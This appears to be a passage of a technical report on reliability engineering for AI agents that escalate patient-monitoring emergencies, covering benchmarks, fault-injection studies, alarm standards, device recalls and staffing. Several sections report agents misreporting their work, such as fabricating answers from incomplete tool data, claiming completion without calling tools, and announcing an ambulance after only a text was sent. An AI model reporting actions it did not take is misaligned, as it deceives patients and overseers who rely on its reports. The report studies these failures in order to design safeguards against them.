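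The starting error rate is very high, partly because the models were older, such as GPT-4o-mini, and the prompt didn't list the tools' parameters. The size of the increase may not apply to current agents, but the mechanism should, because a lookup for the wrong patient returns a normal record.

Gurram also had language models judge the same pairs of runs, and the models detected an increase of only 2.5 points. They could compare the answers with descriptions of the tasks, but not with the correct values. Similarly, an evaluator without the right address would have no reason to fault a fluent emergency call that gave the wrong one.

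Faults in the tools tend to persist too. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) classified failures reported by users and developers of 1,774 open-source tool servers. About 91% were permanent until someone fixed them, 8% came and went in bursts, and fewer than 1% were brief. These figures overstate how often faults last, because people are more likely to report a fault that keeps happening. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that a second attempt will work.

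When the researchers injected this mix of faults into agents' tools, the average task score fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its score as one with 20 billion.

### Succeeding on every attempt

Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds on one attempt. τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines as the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the simplest case, where the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*:

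```
One task:        pass^k = p^k
Several tasks:   pass^k = average of p^k over the tasks
```

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they complete a given task. Suppose that each succeeds 80% of the time. If the first has an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass^5 (the chance of getting a task right five times in a row, averaged over tasks) is 33%. If the second always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two, its pass^5 is 80%.

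Both patterns appear in Thinkingbox, a benchmark that Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran on 18 models. It has 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. An attempt counts as a success only if the records end up exactly right, with nothing missing and nothing extra. Each model tried every task 20 times:

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
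|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of passing any task on each attempt, it would be unlikely to pass even one of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts. It did so on 241 tasks, so its successes and failures are strongly clustered by task.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have similar average scores but would need to be handled differently in an emergency service. GPT-6 Astra got the same result on all 20 attempts for three-quarters of the tasks, so developers could find many of its failures by testing in advance, but retrying during an emergency would seldom help. Kimi-K3 completed nearly every task at least once, so retrying would often work, provided that something detected the first failure and the first attempt had done no harm.

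That failure is hard to detect. Across 12 models, 81% of the failed attempts ended normally after at least one call that changed a record. In 67% of the failures, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. A service that counted an emergency as handled because the agent made a call and finished normally would miss most failures of this kind.

Other results from 2026 also show that repeated success is harder than occasional success:

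- In the coding tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, against 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on more tasks (47 against 36).
- On the hardest tasks in a benchmark called CAR-bench, leading agents succeeded three times out of three less than half the time, according to *Skill Roulette* (2026).
- In one category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents didn't get a single task right on all three attempts.

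*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) notes that consistency between runs has also improved more slowly than accuracy on various agent benchmarks. For the 74-year-old, a model that does slightly worse on average but behaves the same way every time may be the better choice, as long as tests have shown that it handles this kind of emergency.

### When tools time out or return false results

*PatientAgentBench* did not deliberately break its tools. Fault-injection studies do, by placing software between the agent and a tool that replaces some of the results. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected one fault per run into tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Six models took part in 1,920 runs. Because agents vary anyway, the study compared the final state of each run with that of a run without a fault:

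| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem | Ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| The correct result | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| A timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| "This tool is unavailable" | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| An error about a renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| A plausible but wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The agents nearly always noticed an explicit error but missed 41% of the wrong values. Even without faults, two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so the missing tool was the only fault that clearly changed the outcome.

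The last row offers limited reassurance because the fault changed what the tool reported but not the underlying records. An agent could therefore pass the wrong value to the user and still finish in the expected state. Similarly, an agent could give a dispatcher the wrong address without changing the address database.

Some obvious remedies did not work. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each result after every tool call, and they noticed no more of the wrong values (59.6% with the instruction, 60.6% without). In all three model families, versions that reasoned at length noticed fewer faults than the ordinary versions, although they changed their plans more often. Kraishan judged noticing by what the agent wrote, so a silent correction would count as a miss.

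Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents in 2,100 runs with nine types of fault. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. In 6% to 26%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, a broader category of error than fabricated completion. Incomplete tool results are especially dangerous. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half the rows.

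When a tool returned only part of the data without an error, 38% of runs ended in a false answer, compared with 15% when the tool denied access. Most agents that were denied access reported the failure. An emergency agent might encounter the same fault if a contact lookup returned only one of three names. It could phone that person and then report that it had tried everyone.

Telling the agents never to invent a value reduced false answers overall from 17% to 14%, but not when the data was incomplete. An agent can't follow that instruction if it hasn't detected that data is missing. Adding a stronger model to monitor the agent and code to check its answers brought the overall rate down to 11%. The rate with incomplete data fell proportionally less, from 38% to 32%, because these safeguards acted only after an error had appeared.

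Some false results carry a success code. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes a test in which tools return code 200 with an empty or incomplete answer. Emergency calls that carry only data can get similar replies.

Old data is hard to handle for much the same reason. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) replayed agents' runs with altered tool results. For the weakest of their five agents, retrying after timeouts raised the success rate from as low as 30% to 100%. When the tool returned outdated values, that agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever remedy they tried.

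Retrying a tool call after a timeout can repeat an action that had already succeeded. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this in a small simulation where an agent sent a welcome message or recorded an invoice, using tools that sometimes timed out after completing the action. The agent repeated an action in 20% to 76% of runs, depending on how often faults occurred. Checking first whether the action had already happened reduced this to between 0% and 20%. The prompt had told the agent to retry without checking, so the 20% to 76% range shows the effect of blind retrying, not how often agents choose to do it.

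The software around the model can also cause fabricated completion. In Gurram's tests, agents reported results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This was largely because the software accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same output, then delivered the answer without running the call. In a monitoring system with the same design, a model could write a request to phone the call centre followed by "I've called an ambulance", and the patient would hear that message even though the system never placed the call.

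Most of the models in these fault-injection studies were smaller or older than the best ones available in late 2026. But stronger models also have trouble with failed tool calls. In Thinkingbox, 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts included a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup from which it did not recover. These problems may not have caused every failure, because Li and colleagues applied this label first whenever more than one label fitted.

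### Faults to inject into the 02:10 case

None of these studies broke the tools of an agent that calls for help. A developer could do so in a simulation of the 74-year-old's emergency:

| Tool | Injected fault | What a reliable agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Address lookup | Returns the patient's previous address | Notices that the oximeter's hub is somewhere else, and gives the dispatcher both addresses |
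| Contact list | Returns one contact out of three, without an error | Sees that the care plan names three people, and asks for the others |
| Call to the call centre | Times out after the dispatcher has answered | Finds out whether the call went through before reporting a new emergency |
| Text to the daughter | Returns "true" although her phone is off | Reports the text as sent, and doesn't claim that she has read it |
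| Latest reading | Returns the 02:15 value at 02:40 | Tells the dispatcher how old the reading is |

The simulation should also record what information was available to the agent. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though the agent received contradictory information in only one of them. If every record contains the patient's previous address, no agent could detect the error from its tools, and the service has to fix its records. If the hub reports a different location and the agent still reads out the old address, the agent is responsible for the error.

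## Timers, acknowledgements and retries in fixed code

An agent that misreads a tool result usually carries on as if nothing were wrong, so something outside the model has to detect that nobody has taken on the case and try again. Fixed code suits this job because it only has to compare a clock with a deadline. In the design described here, the model assesses how urgent a case is and selects what to ask and say, while fixed code determines when time has run out and what happens next.

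### Six states

The code treats each possible emergency as an event that is always in exactly one of six states. The time limits here are invented, and clinicians would have to set the real ones.

| State | What it means | Time limit | When time runs out | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event open | Fixed code has recorded the event and the model is rating it | 30 seconds | Apply a default rating | User alerted, contact attempted |
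| User alerted | The alarm is sounding and the agent has asked a question | 90 seconds | Start contacting people | Contact attempted, closed |
| Contact attempted | Calls or messages have gone out, but nobody has accepted the case | 60 seconds per attempt | Try the next person or another route | Acknowledged |
| Acknowledged | A named person has accepted the case | 15 minutes | Ask for news, and start contacting people again if there is none | Handed over, contact attempted |
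| Handed over | Someone who can help is with the patient or speaking to them | 60 minutes | Ask for the outcome | Closed, contact attempted |
| Closed | Someone has recorded the outcome | None | | None |

The table permits nine of the 30 possible moves between states. The most important move it excludes is from "contact attempted" to "closed". The Samsung assistant effectively made that move when it announced an ambulance because a text message had been sent.

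The model can't close an event by itself either. If it rates an event as "review tomorrow", the code skips the alarm and adds it to the morning nurse's list with a longer time limit, but somebody still has to accept the event. An event can go straight from "user alerted" to "closed" only if the patient gives a clear answer and the reading returns to its usual level.

In pseudocode:

```
when a detector raises an alert:
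    if the patient has an unfinished event: add the alert to it
    else: create an event number, save it, enter EVENT_OPEN

when the model requests a move:
    if the table permits it: save the new state and its deadline
    else: refuse, and log the request

every 5 seconds, for each event past its deadline:
    EVENT_OPEN:         apply the default rating
    USER_ALERTED:       start contacting people
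    CONTACT_ATTEMPTED:  try the next person or route
    ACKNOWLEDGED:       ask for news; if none, contact again
    HANDED_OVER:        ask for the outcome; if none, tell staff
```

This code gives every unfinished event a deadline, so an emergency never stalls silently. Once it has started contacting people, it tries again about every minute until somebody accepts, though it can't make anyone answer. Because this works only while the code is running, it should save every change of state so that a restarted server can resume the event, and a second server should take over the checks if the first one stops.

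### When the model gives no usable answer

A model can stall, lose its connection or return output that fixed code can't read. When Zhang and colleagues tested the model in SuperSenseDoctor on 24 scenarios, one response lacked the structured record that the system required. The code should apply the default whether an answer is late or unreadable.

The time limit has to suit the model's speed. SuperSenseDoctor's model usually answered within about seven seconds, so 30 seconds would be generous. Sentinel was much slower, so the same limit would run out before it finished most of its readings. A service with a slow model could sound the alarm immediately and let the model finish its rating during the time the patient has to reply.

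When the model fails, the fixed code should choose a default response based on the data it already has. For the 74-year-old, five minutes at 85% or less could count as an emergency, which would trigger a loud alarm and then an ambulance if nobody answers. A milder event could go to a nurse. Calling an ambulance for every event would be a poor default because most events are probably harmless. At a service with 500 patients who each generate five alerts a day, the median under the Copenhagen rules, about 100 events would arrive during a one-hour failure.

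### One number for each event

To keep a retry from sending a second ambulance, the code gives the event a number, such as E-4471, before it contacts anyone, and includes the number in every call and message. A computer that receives E-4471 twice can ignore the second copy, but a human dispatcher needs to be told that the call is a repeat. The repeat call should therefore begin: "This is a second call about event E-4471 at 14 Mill Lane, Flat 3B. The first call was cut off."

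Every escalation route has to use the same event number, including calls that nurses make from their own desks. New alerts join the existing event until it closes. If the patient's oxygen falls again after that, the code creates a new event number. Otherwise, the receiving software might discard the second emergency as a duplicate.

When the code can't determine whether the first call got through, it should call again. A duplicate call wastes a dispatcher's time and perhaps an ambulance trip, but the patient could die if no call gets through.

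### What the alarm standard requires

The international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment is IEC 60601-1-8. In an amendment to it, the standards body IEC (2020) distinguishes three kinds of system that send alarms to staff elsewhere:

| Kind of system | What it does | What the standard requires |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Passes on information about alarms without guaranteeing delivery | A warning on remote devices that staff must not rely on them to receive alarms |
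| Confirmed delivery | Each part confirms that the alarm reached the next part | A technical alarm on all relevant receiving devices if communication fails |
| Confirmed delivery with a human response | Also lets the recipient accept or reject responsibility | A visible record of the response on the device, and a way to withdraw it |

The standard gives one-way paging as an example of a system that needs the warning. A text to the daughter that returns only "true" is much the same. The text may bring help, but the service can't count on it.

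The standard also has separate terms for the ways an attempt can end, which map well onto the six states:

| What happens | Term in the standard | What the code should do |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient takes the case | Responsibility accepted | Move to "acknowledged" |
| The recipient refuses | Responsibility rejected | Try the next person immediately |
| Nobody responds within the set period | Responsibility undefined | Try the next person, and this one again later |
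| The alarm can't get through | Technical alarm | Try another route to the same person |

An unanswered phone and a broken connection call for different remedies, so an agent that logs both as "failed" loses useful information.

In the standard, "acknowledged" means that someone has silenced the sound, while accepting responsibility is a separate function. An agent connected to hospital alarm equipment could therefore receive "acknowledged" when a nurse has only pressed mute, and wrongly stop looking for help.

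The standard allows silencing with or without a time limit, but a related document, IEC 60601-4-4, includes a recommendation on prohibiting silencing without one. The 15-minute limit on the "acknowledged" state serves a similar purpose, because the person who accepted the case may fall asleep or have to handle another emergency.

For each level of urgency, the service has to decide whose acceptance counts as an acknowledgement. A neighbour who agrees to go can open the door but can't treat the patient. In an emergency, the code should record replies from the neighbour and the nurse, but only the call centre's acceptance should move the event to "acknowledged".

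Manufacturers must also disclose how long an alarm takes to leave the device, and the longest delay before the remote alarm sounds or a failure warning appears. Testers check these delays under the heaviest load expected in normal use. If the system keeps a log for the organisation, nobody may edit or delete its entries.

The definition of "responsibility undefined" gives only "a specified period" for a reply, so the developer has to choose a period that is short enough. The standard covers medical equipment and may not apply to an agent that reads data from a consumer watch, but its distinctions would be useful there too.

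### How much a second route helps

Suppose that a call gets through on each of two routes 98% of the time. If their faults are independent:

```
Both fail:  0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000
```

If every fault comes from a phone network that both routes use, the second route adds nothing. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between:

| Share of each route's faults that also block the other route | Both fail, per 10,000 emergencies |
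|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| A tenth | 23 |
| Half | 101 |
| All | 200 |

Even if only a tenth of the faults are shared, a double failure is almost six times as likely as with independent routes. Developers should look for shared parts before they add more routes. A server's internet phone service and a mobile phone on the nurse's desk might both take the call centre's number from the same outdated list. Two messaging apps on the daughter's phone both fail if its battery is flat. A hub in the patient's home with its own SIM card would be a better backup for the server, since it could still place a call if the server went down.

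The IEC amendment mentions a redundant communication pathway as one way to keep equipment safe when communication fails, but does not require one. The arithmetic also covers only the connection, and a second line does not help if the alert gets through but the daughter it is meant for is asleep.

### The iRhythm transmission limit

A lack of alarms can mean that the patient is well or that the equipment has stopped sending. Patients who wore the Zio AT, a heart monitor from the US company iRhythm, couldn't tell which was true. The monitor is a patch worn for up to 14 days, with a small gateway that sends recordings over the mobile network to a monitoring centre. The device could send only 100 recordings triggered by the patient and 500 triggered automatically, according to the FDA's *Warning Letter iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474* (2023). After that, the centre received no new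 ones.

FDA inspectors (2022) listed 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes that required notifying a doctor but went unreported during monitoring because of the limit. One patient lost consciousness during 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, and the device did not report it until a week later. In another case, a doctor who had asked for immediate notification learned of a patient's fatal rhythm eight days afterwards.

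The device gave patients no sign that automatic sending had stopped. According to the patient manual, the patch and gateway "do not flash or make noise" when working normally, so a monitor that had reached its limit looked just like one that was working.

iRhythm argued that the limit was a design limitation rather than a defect. The FDA replied that devices were reaching it more often than expected, and that the company had known of complaints since at least 2019. The complaints included two deaths, although the letter does not establish that earlier notification would have saved either patient. The monitor stayed on the market, and the FDA later cleared some of its earlier design changes, as MedTech Dive reported.

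The limits are still 100 and 500, but iRhythm's *Clinical Reference Manual* now discloses them. When a device approaches a limit, staff contact the doctor and the patient to arrange a replacement. The patch can send up to four recordings an hour for each type of abnormal rhythm. If each recording counts towards the limit, one persistent abnormal rhythm could use up all 500 in 125 hours, just over five days into a 14-day wear.

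Staff also contact the patient if no data arrives for "a sustained period". That may be adequate for a monitor that iRhythm says is not for critical care, but the 74-year-old's service needs to know within minutes. The hub could send a signal every minute. The signal would need to include the time of the last good reading, because the hub may be working while the oximeter's battery is flat. After three missed signals, the server would open a fault event and someone would phone about the equipment. If the patient's oxygen was already low when the signal stopped, the emergency timers should keep running.

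The hub has to monitor the server as well. If the server doesn't reply, the hub should sound an alarm in the home, because a failed server can't send alerts.

### Recordings that nobody reviewed at Philips

These regular signals would not have exposed a failure at Philips, because its heart monitors were sending data normally. From July 2022 to July 2024, the company's software did not pass some recordings to the technicians who were supposed to review them, according to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*. Some of those recordings showed abnormal rhythms that met the criteria for notifying the patient's doctor. The FDA has received reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem and has put the recall in its most serious category.

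The FDA's recall database entry, *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), gives the cause as a disabled analysis step and lists 41,282 customers. The fault affected software versions 6.5 to 7.4, so it outlasted several updates. Philips' *Statement On Mobile Cardiac Telemetry (MCT) Service and Event Diagnostic Service Recall* (2025) describes the cause as "a software configuration issue" and reports that the service is working normally again.

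A deadline helps only if it starts early enough. If the software creates an event after the analysis step, a recording that the step drops never gets an event or a deadline. The code should therefore create the event as soon as a detector's alert arrives, before any further analysis.

Missing paperwork should not delay escalation. FDA inspectors found that iRhythm's system collected recordings from patients whose registration was incomplete but did not report those recordings to doctors, in some cases because billing or insurance information was missing.

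Two routine checks would catch many of the remaining failures. Every night, the code can compare the number of alerts received with the total number that staff reviewed, that a named rule closed or that are still open. If the totals don't match, some alerts have gone missing. Each day, the service can also send a test alert for an invented patient through the whole system, without calling the real emergency number, and check that it reaches a member of staff.

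Such checks have to continue after launch, because someone can disable a step after the system has passed all its tests. Research provides little guidance on this. Only 14 of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed were mainly about whether an agent's behaviour stays acceptable over time.

### Are fixed rules too brittle?

Neither company's failure involved a language model, so fixed code shouldn't be assumed to be safe. iRhythm's limit was a fixed rule, and the software applied it even when a patient's heart was failing.

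Rules also handle language badly. The keyword controller, for example, missed every paraphrase. When the agent phones for help, the neighbour might answer, "Give me two minutes, I'm looking for my shoes." The daughter might say, "I'll ring the doctor in the morning." Code that waits for someone to press 1 would treat both replies as silence, even though the neighbour has agreed to come and the daughter has not.

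This objection is right about meaning but much weaker about time. Mirto and colleagues point out that goals such as "escalate appropriately" are incomplete and depend on context, which makes them hard to specify and test. "Try another contact if nobody accepts within 60 seconds" is easy to test. With nine permitted moves and five time limits, developers can check every one of them. A sensible division would be:

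| Leave to the model | Keep in fixed code |
|---|---|
| Rating the urgency and giving reasons | Creating the event and starting the clock |
| Interpreting what the patient or a contact says | Deciding when the time for a reply is over |
| Choosing whom to try first | Making sure that everyone on the list gets a call |
| Answering the dispatcher's questions | Supplying the address and the event number |
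| Asking for more time, with a reason | Granting it once |

The rule in the last row removes some of the brittleness. If the patient says "Hold on, I'm putting the clip back" just before the 90 seconds run out, the model can request another minute. The code grants only one extension, so repeated requests can't delay help by more than a minute.

The model will sometimes mistake a vague reply for an acceptance. For ambulance calls, the code could therefore also require an incident number from the dispatcher before recording the event as acknowledged.

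### The 02:10 case, minute by minute

In this run, the first call to the emergency call centre fails:

| Time | State | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | No event yet | The patient's oxygen falls below 85%, and the five-minute rule starts counting. |
| 02:15:00 | Event open | Fixed code creates event E-4471 and gives the model 30 seconds. |
| 02:15:20 | User alerted | The model rates the event as an emergency. The alarm sounds, the bedside speaker asks whether the patient needs help, and the night nurse receives the event. |
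| 02:16:20 | User alerted | Nobody has replied, so the alarm gets louder and the agent phones the patient. |
| 02:16:50 | Contact attempted | The 90 seconds are over. The code starts calls to the emergency call centre, the neighbour and the daughter. |
| 02:17:00 | Contact attempted | A dispatcher answers, and the agent begins with the address. |
| 02:17:15 | Contact attempted | The line drops. The code records a technical failure, and the state stays the same because nobody has accepted the case. |
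| 02:17:20 | Contact attempted | The code calls again over a separate mobile network. The agent explains that this is a second call about E-4471. |
| 02:18:30 | Acknowledged | The dispatcher confirms that an ambulance is on its way and gives an incident number. |
| 02:19:00 | Acknowledged | The neighbour answers on the second attempt and goes to get the key. The daughter's phone has gone to voicemail, which the code does not count as an acceptance. |
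| 02:20:00 | Acknowledged | A new reading shows 83%. The agent is still on the line and tells the dispatcher. |
| 02:23:00 | Acknowledged | The neighbour reports that the patient is awake but confused, and the agent passes this on. |
| 02:31:00 | Handed over | The crew arrives, and the neighbour confirms this through the bedside speaker. |
| 02:55:00 | Closed | The crew tells the nurse that they are taking the patient to hospital, and the nurse records the outcome. |

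The dropped call caused a delay of about 20 seconds. An agent that treated an answered call as a success might have stopped trying at 02:17, without confirming whether the dispatcher had sent anyone. If the ambulance had not arrived by 02:33:30, the 15-minute limit would have expired and the code would have contacted the dispatcher for an update.

If the model had failed at 02:15, the default would have started the alarm at 02:15:30, only ten seconds later than in the table. The failure would have affected the call to the dispatcher more, because fixed code can read out an address and the latest readings but can't answer questions about them. It would have had to connect the nurse.

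## Human fallback and how it fails

Connecting a patient to a nurse helps only if a nurse is free, answers, and learns enough about the patient to take over. Any of these conditions can fail even when the software works perfectly.

### Three jobs for a human

Staff can approve an emergency call before the agent makes it, take over a conversation that is already under way, or review alerts afterwards.

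Reviewing alerts afterwards is too late to help a patient whose emergency was missed, but it can reveal faults in the system. Random spot checks, however, find few missed emergencies. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, the system left 884 unflagged, and two of those were emergencies. A nurse who checked a random tenth of the 884 would find a missed emergency about once in every five such reviews. A more productive review starts with patients who later went to hospital or died and examines what the agent did with their alerts.

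When minutes matter, the choice is between approving the call first and letting the agent call while a nurse joins. Suppose that a nurse takes two minutes to decide, rejects 90% of false alarms and wrongly rejects 5% of true emergencies. With these invented figures, the same 1,000 alerts would give:

| | Agent calls first, nurse joins | Nurse approves first |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies that lead to a call (of 20) | 18 | About 17 |
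| Unnecessary calls | 98 | About 10 |
| Delay added to each call | None | 2 minutes |

Requiring human approval prevents about 88 unnecessary calls but delays 17 necessary ones and blocks another. In cardiac arrest, each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival, so the agent should call before seeking approval. For a patient whose weight has risen slowly over a week, avoiding unnecessary calls justifies the risk of delaying or blocking a necessary one.

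Falling oxygen lies between the two, and a third rule suits it better. Under this rule, the call goes ahead at a set time unless a nurse cancels it. The night nurse received the 74-year-old's event at 02:15:20, and the code started phoning for help at 02:16:50. The nurse could use those 90 seconds to check the readings while the agent tried to wake the patient, so the check would add no delay. Any rule that requires a human's confirmation, as SuperSenseDoctor's does, should have a time limit, because otherwise one sleeping person can block the ambulance.

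### What the heart-failure trials found

The best evidence on whether human responders help comes from studies of heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can build up over days. Four large trials, none of which used a language model, randomly assigned patients to home monitoring or usual care.

*Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) reports on Tele-HF, a trial that asked 826 US patients to phone an automated line daily and answer questions about their symptoms and weight on the keypad. Certain answers raised an alert. Staff at the patients' cardiology practices checked the answers on weekdays, so an alert on Friday night could wait until Monday. Within 180 days, 52.3% of the monitored patients had returned to hospital or died, compared with 51.5% of those receiving usual care.

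*Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients* (Ong, Romano and colleagues, 2016) describes how BEAT-HF used a central team of nurses in California to review readings every day. The nurses phoned patients whose weight, blood pressure, heart rate or symptoms crossed a threshold, and could notify the patient's doctor or advise the patient to call 911. Of 221,211 observations, 18,531 crossed a threshold. Hospital readmission rates were again about the same, at 50.8% with monitoring and 49.2% without.

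The German trial TIM-HF2 had a better result. Koehler, Koehler and colleagues (2018) report in *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* that 61 of 765 monitored patients died, compared with 89 of 773 under usual care. Four physicians and five nurses staffed the monitoring centre from 08:00 to 16:00 every day. For the other 16 hours, one physician was on site and another was on call at home.

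An earlier trial by the same group, TIM-HF, had found no such benefit, according to *Impact of remote telemedical management on mortality and hospitalizations in ambulatory patients* (2011). In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 means a lower rate of death with monitoring:

| Trial | Who responded | Patients who kept sending data | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF | Practice staff, on weekdays | 55% of users in the last week | 0.97 (0.73–1.30) |
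| BEAT-HF | Central nurses, daily | 55% in the first month | 0.85 (0.64–1.13) |
| TIM-HF | Physician-led centre, day and night | 81% | 0.97 (0.67–1.41) |
| TIM-HF2 | Physician-led centre, day and night | 97% | 0.70 (0.50–0.96) |

The third column allows only a rough comparison, because the trials defined regular use differently. The differences in the last column could also be due to chance, since all four intervals overlap.

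The TIM-HF2 result is less certain than the headline figure of 30% fewer deaths suggests. More patients left the monitored group early (37, against 15 under usual care). When Koehler and colleagues followed every patient's survival to day 393, the hazard ratio for death was 0.74, with a confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.02, which just includes 1 (no effect).

### Was it the staffing?

Kim and colleagues argue that too much data overwhelmed the staff in the failed trials, and that TIM-HF2 succeeded because clinicians were available around the clock and had the authority to change treatment. They present Sentinel as a cheaper way to provide that kind of attention. *Digital Medicine in the Management of Heart Failure*, a recent review, also credits continuous staffing, along with a set plan for responding.

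The first half of the argument doesn't fit Tele-HF well. Its 29,163 alerts came from 33 practices that enrolled patients from 2006 through 2009, which is roughly one alert per practice per working day. Chaudhry and colleagues report that cardiologists reviewed the alerts and acted on them, for example by adjusting medication. TIM-HF2 staff also reviewed all the incoming data rather than discarding readings, and used a set of rules only to set the order of review, according to *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation*.

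TIM-HF is the main problem for the second half. It also had specialists available 24 hours a day, as *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*, a history of the German programme, points out, and it had no effect on deaths. Round-the-clock staffing therefore can't be the whole explanation. TIM-HF2 differed in several other ways:

- **Patients.** Everyone in TIM-HF2 had been in hospital with heart failure within the past year, and nobody had major depression. The researchers chose this group because it had seemed to benefit in TIM-HF.
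- **Regular use.** Staff contacted patients within 24 hours if their data stopped arriving. *Digital Health Technologies for Post-Discharge Care after Heart Failure Hospitalisation* cites evidence that compliance strongly influences outcomes, although patients who are getting sicker may also be the ones who stop sending data.
- **Treatment.** The centre started 3,546 medication changes. The BEAT-HF nurses worked separately from the practices that treated their patients.
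- **Risk levels.** A blood test every three months helped staff decide which patients needed the most attention.

The wider evidence doesn't show whether a monitoring centre's staffing hours affect patient outcomes. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a review of 32 trials with 13,294 patients, found inconsistent effects on deaths and readmissions. A direct test would randomly assign similar patients, with the same devices and treatment rules, to a centre staffed on weekdays or one staffed day and night.

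I don't think these trials justify crediting any single ingredient, but authority to change treatment looks at least as important as the hours of cover.

TIM-HF2 also provides little evidence about emergencies like the one at 02:10. Patients sent their readings once a day at a fixed time, so the centre would not have noticed oxygen falling overnight unless the patient phoned. The centre arranged 30 emergency department visits and made more than 100 times as many medication changes. The trial supports having clinicians treat slow deterioration early, which is a different service from sending an ambulance within minutes.

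It was also expensive. The trial's dates and death rates imply that the centre had roughly 160 monitored patients at a time, or about 18 for each member of its daytime staff. In its commentary *Telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, the UK research funder NIHR expected the cost to be high.

### How many staff the alerts require

An agent that flags fewer readings could reduce that cost. On the same 500 readings, Sentinel rated 33.2% as urgent or emergency, while the fixed thresholds flagged 55.8%. Suppose that a service receives 2,000 readings a day and each flagged reading takes a nurse five minutes:

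```
Sentinel:          2,000 × 33.2% =   664 alerts × 5 min = 55 hours
Fixed thresholds:  2,000 × 55.8% = 1,116 alerts × 5 min = 93 hours
```

If a nurse can spend seven hours of a shift on alerts, the service needs about 8 nurses a day with Sentinel and 13 or 14 with the thresholds. But Sentinel missed more of the urgent cases.

AnsibleHealth, the company behind Sentinel, says the model costs $0.34 per reading to run. That would be $680 a day, or about $18 for each staff hour saved, which is cheap for a nurse's time. But this result depends heavily on each alert taking five minutes. If an alert took one minute, the agent would save only 7.5 hours a day, at about $90 an hour. The clinicians in the Sentinel study typically took less than half a minute, but they didn't phone anyone.

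### Queues at night

Daily totals don't show how long readings wait for a nurse, so they can make a single night nurse seem to be enough. Sentinel rated 12.6% of the readings as emergencies, which would be 252 a day at this service, or 10.5 an hour if spread evenly. One nurse who spends five minutes on each could handle 12 an hour.

Alerts don't arrive evenly, though. If they arrive at random and some take longer than others, standard queueing theory gives the average wait for one nurse:

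```
Average wait = 5 min × share of time busy ÷ share of time free
```

| Alerts per hour | Share of time one nurse is busy | Average wait, one nurse | Average wait, two nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| 10.5 | 88% | 35 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

At 10.5 alerts an hour, about one patient in five would wait more than the 60 minutes that Sentinel's emergency level allows. A second nurse would nearly eliminate the wait, even though that nurse would have little to do for much of the night. A manager who cuts night staff because they look idle removes the spare capacity that keeps the queue short.

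Putting the most dangerous cases first also helps. If only a few alerts get top priority, each waits only until the nurse finishes the current case, about four minutes on average at 10.5 alerts an hour. The nurse could also interrupt a less serious case. But ranking makes undertriage more harmful. If the agent rated the 74-year-old as "urgent" instead of "emergency", every new emergency would make the patient wait longer.

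The fixed code should also move to the next route when the wait in the queue for a nurse exceeds the time limit for an event.

### Ignoring the agent and trusting it too much

Staff who receive many false alarms may start to respond slowly or dismiss alarms without looking, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Kim and colleagues cite research in which only 15% of alerts were clinically relevant, and other studies in which clinicians overrode 37.9% to 59.6% of alerts. They also note that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has linked alarms to patient deaths.

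If 85% of alerts are irrelevant, a nurse could reasonably override half of them. The override rate doesn't measure whether the nurse dismissed the right ones. In the example of 1,000 alerts, a nurse who dismissed every flagged case unread would be right 84% of the time but would miss every emergency.

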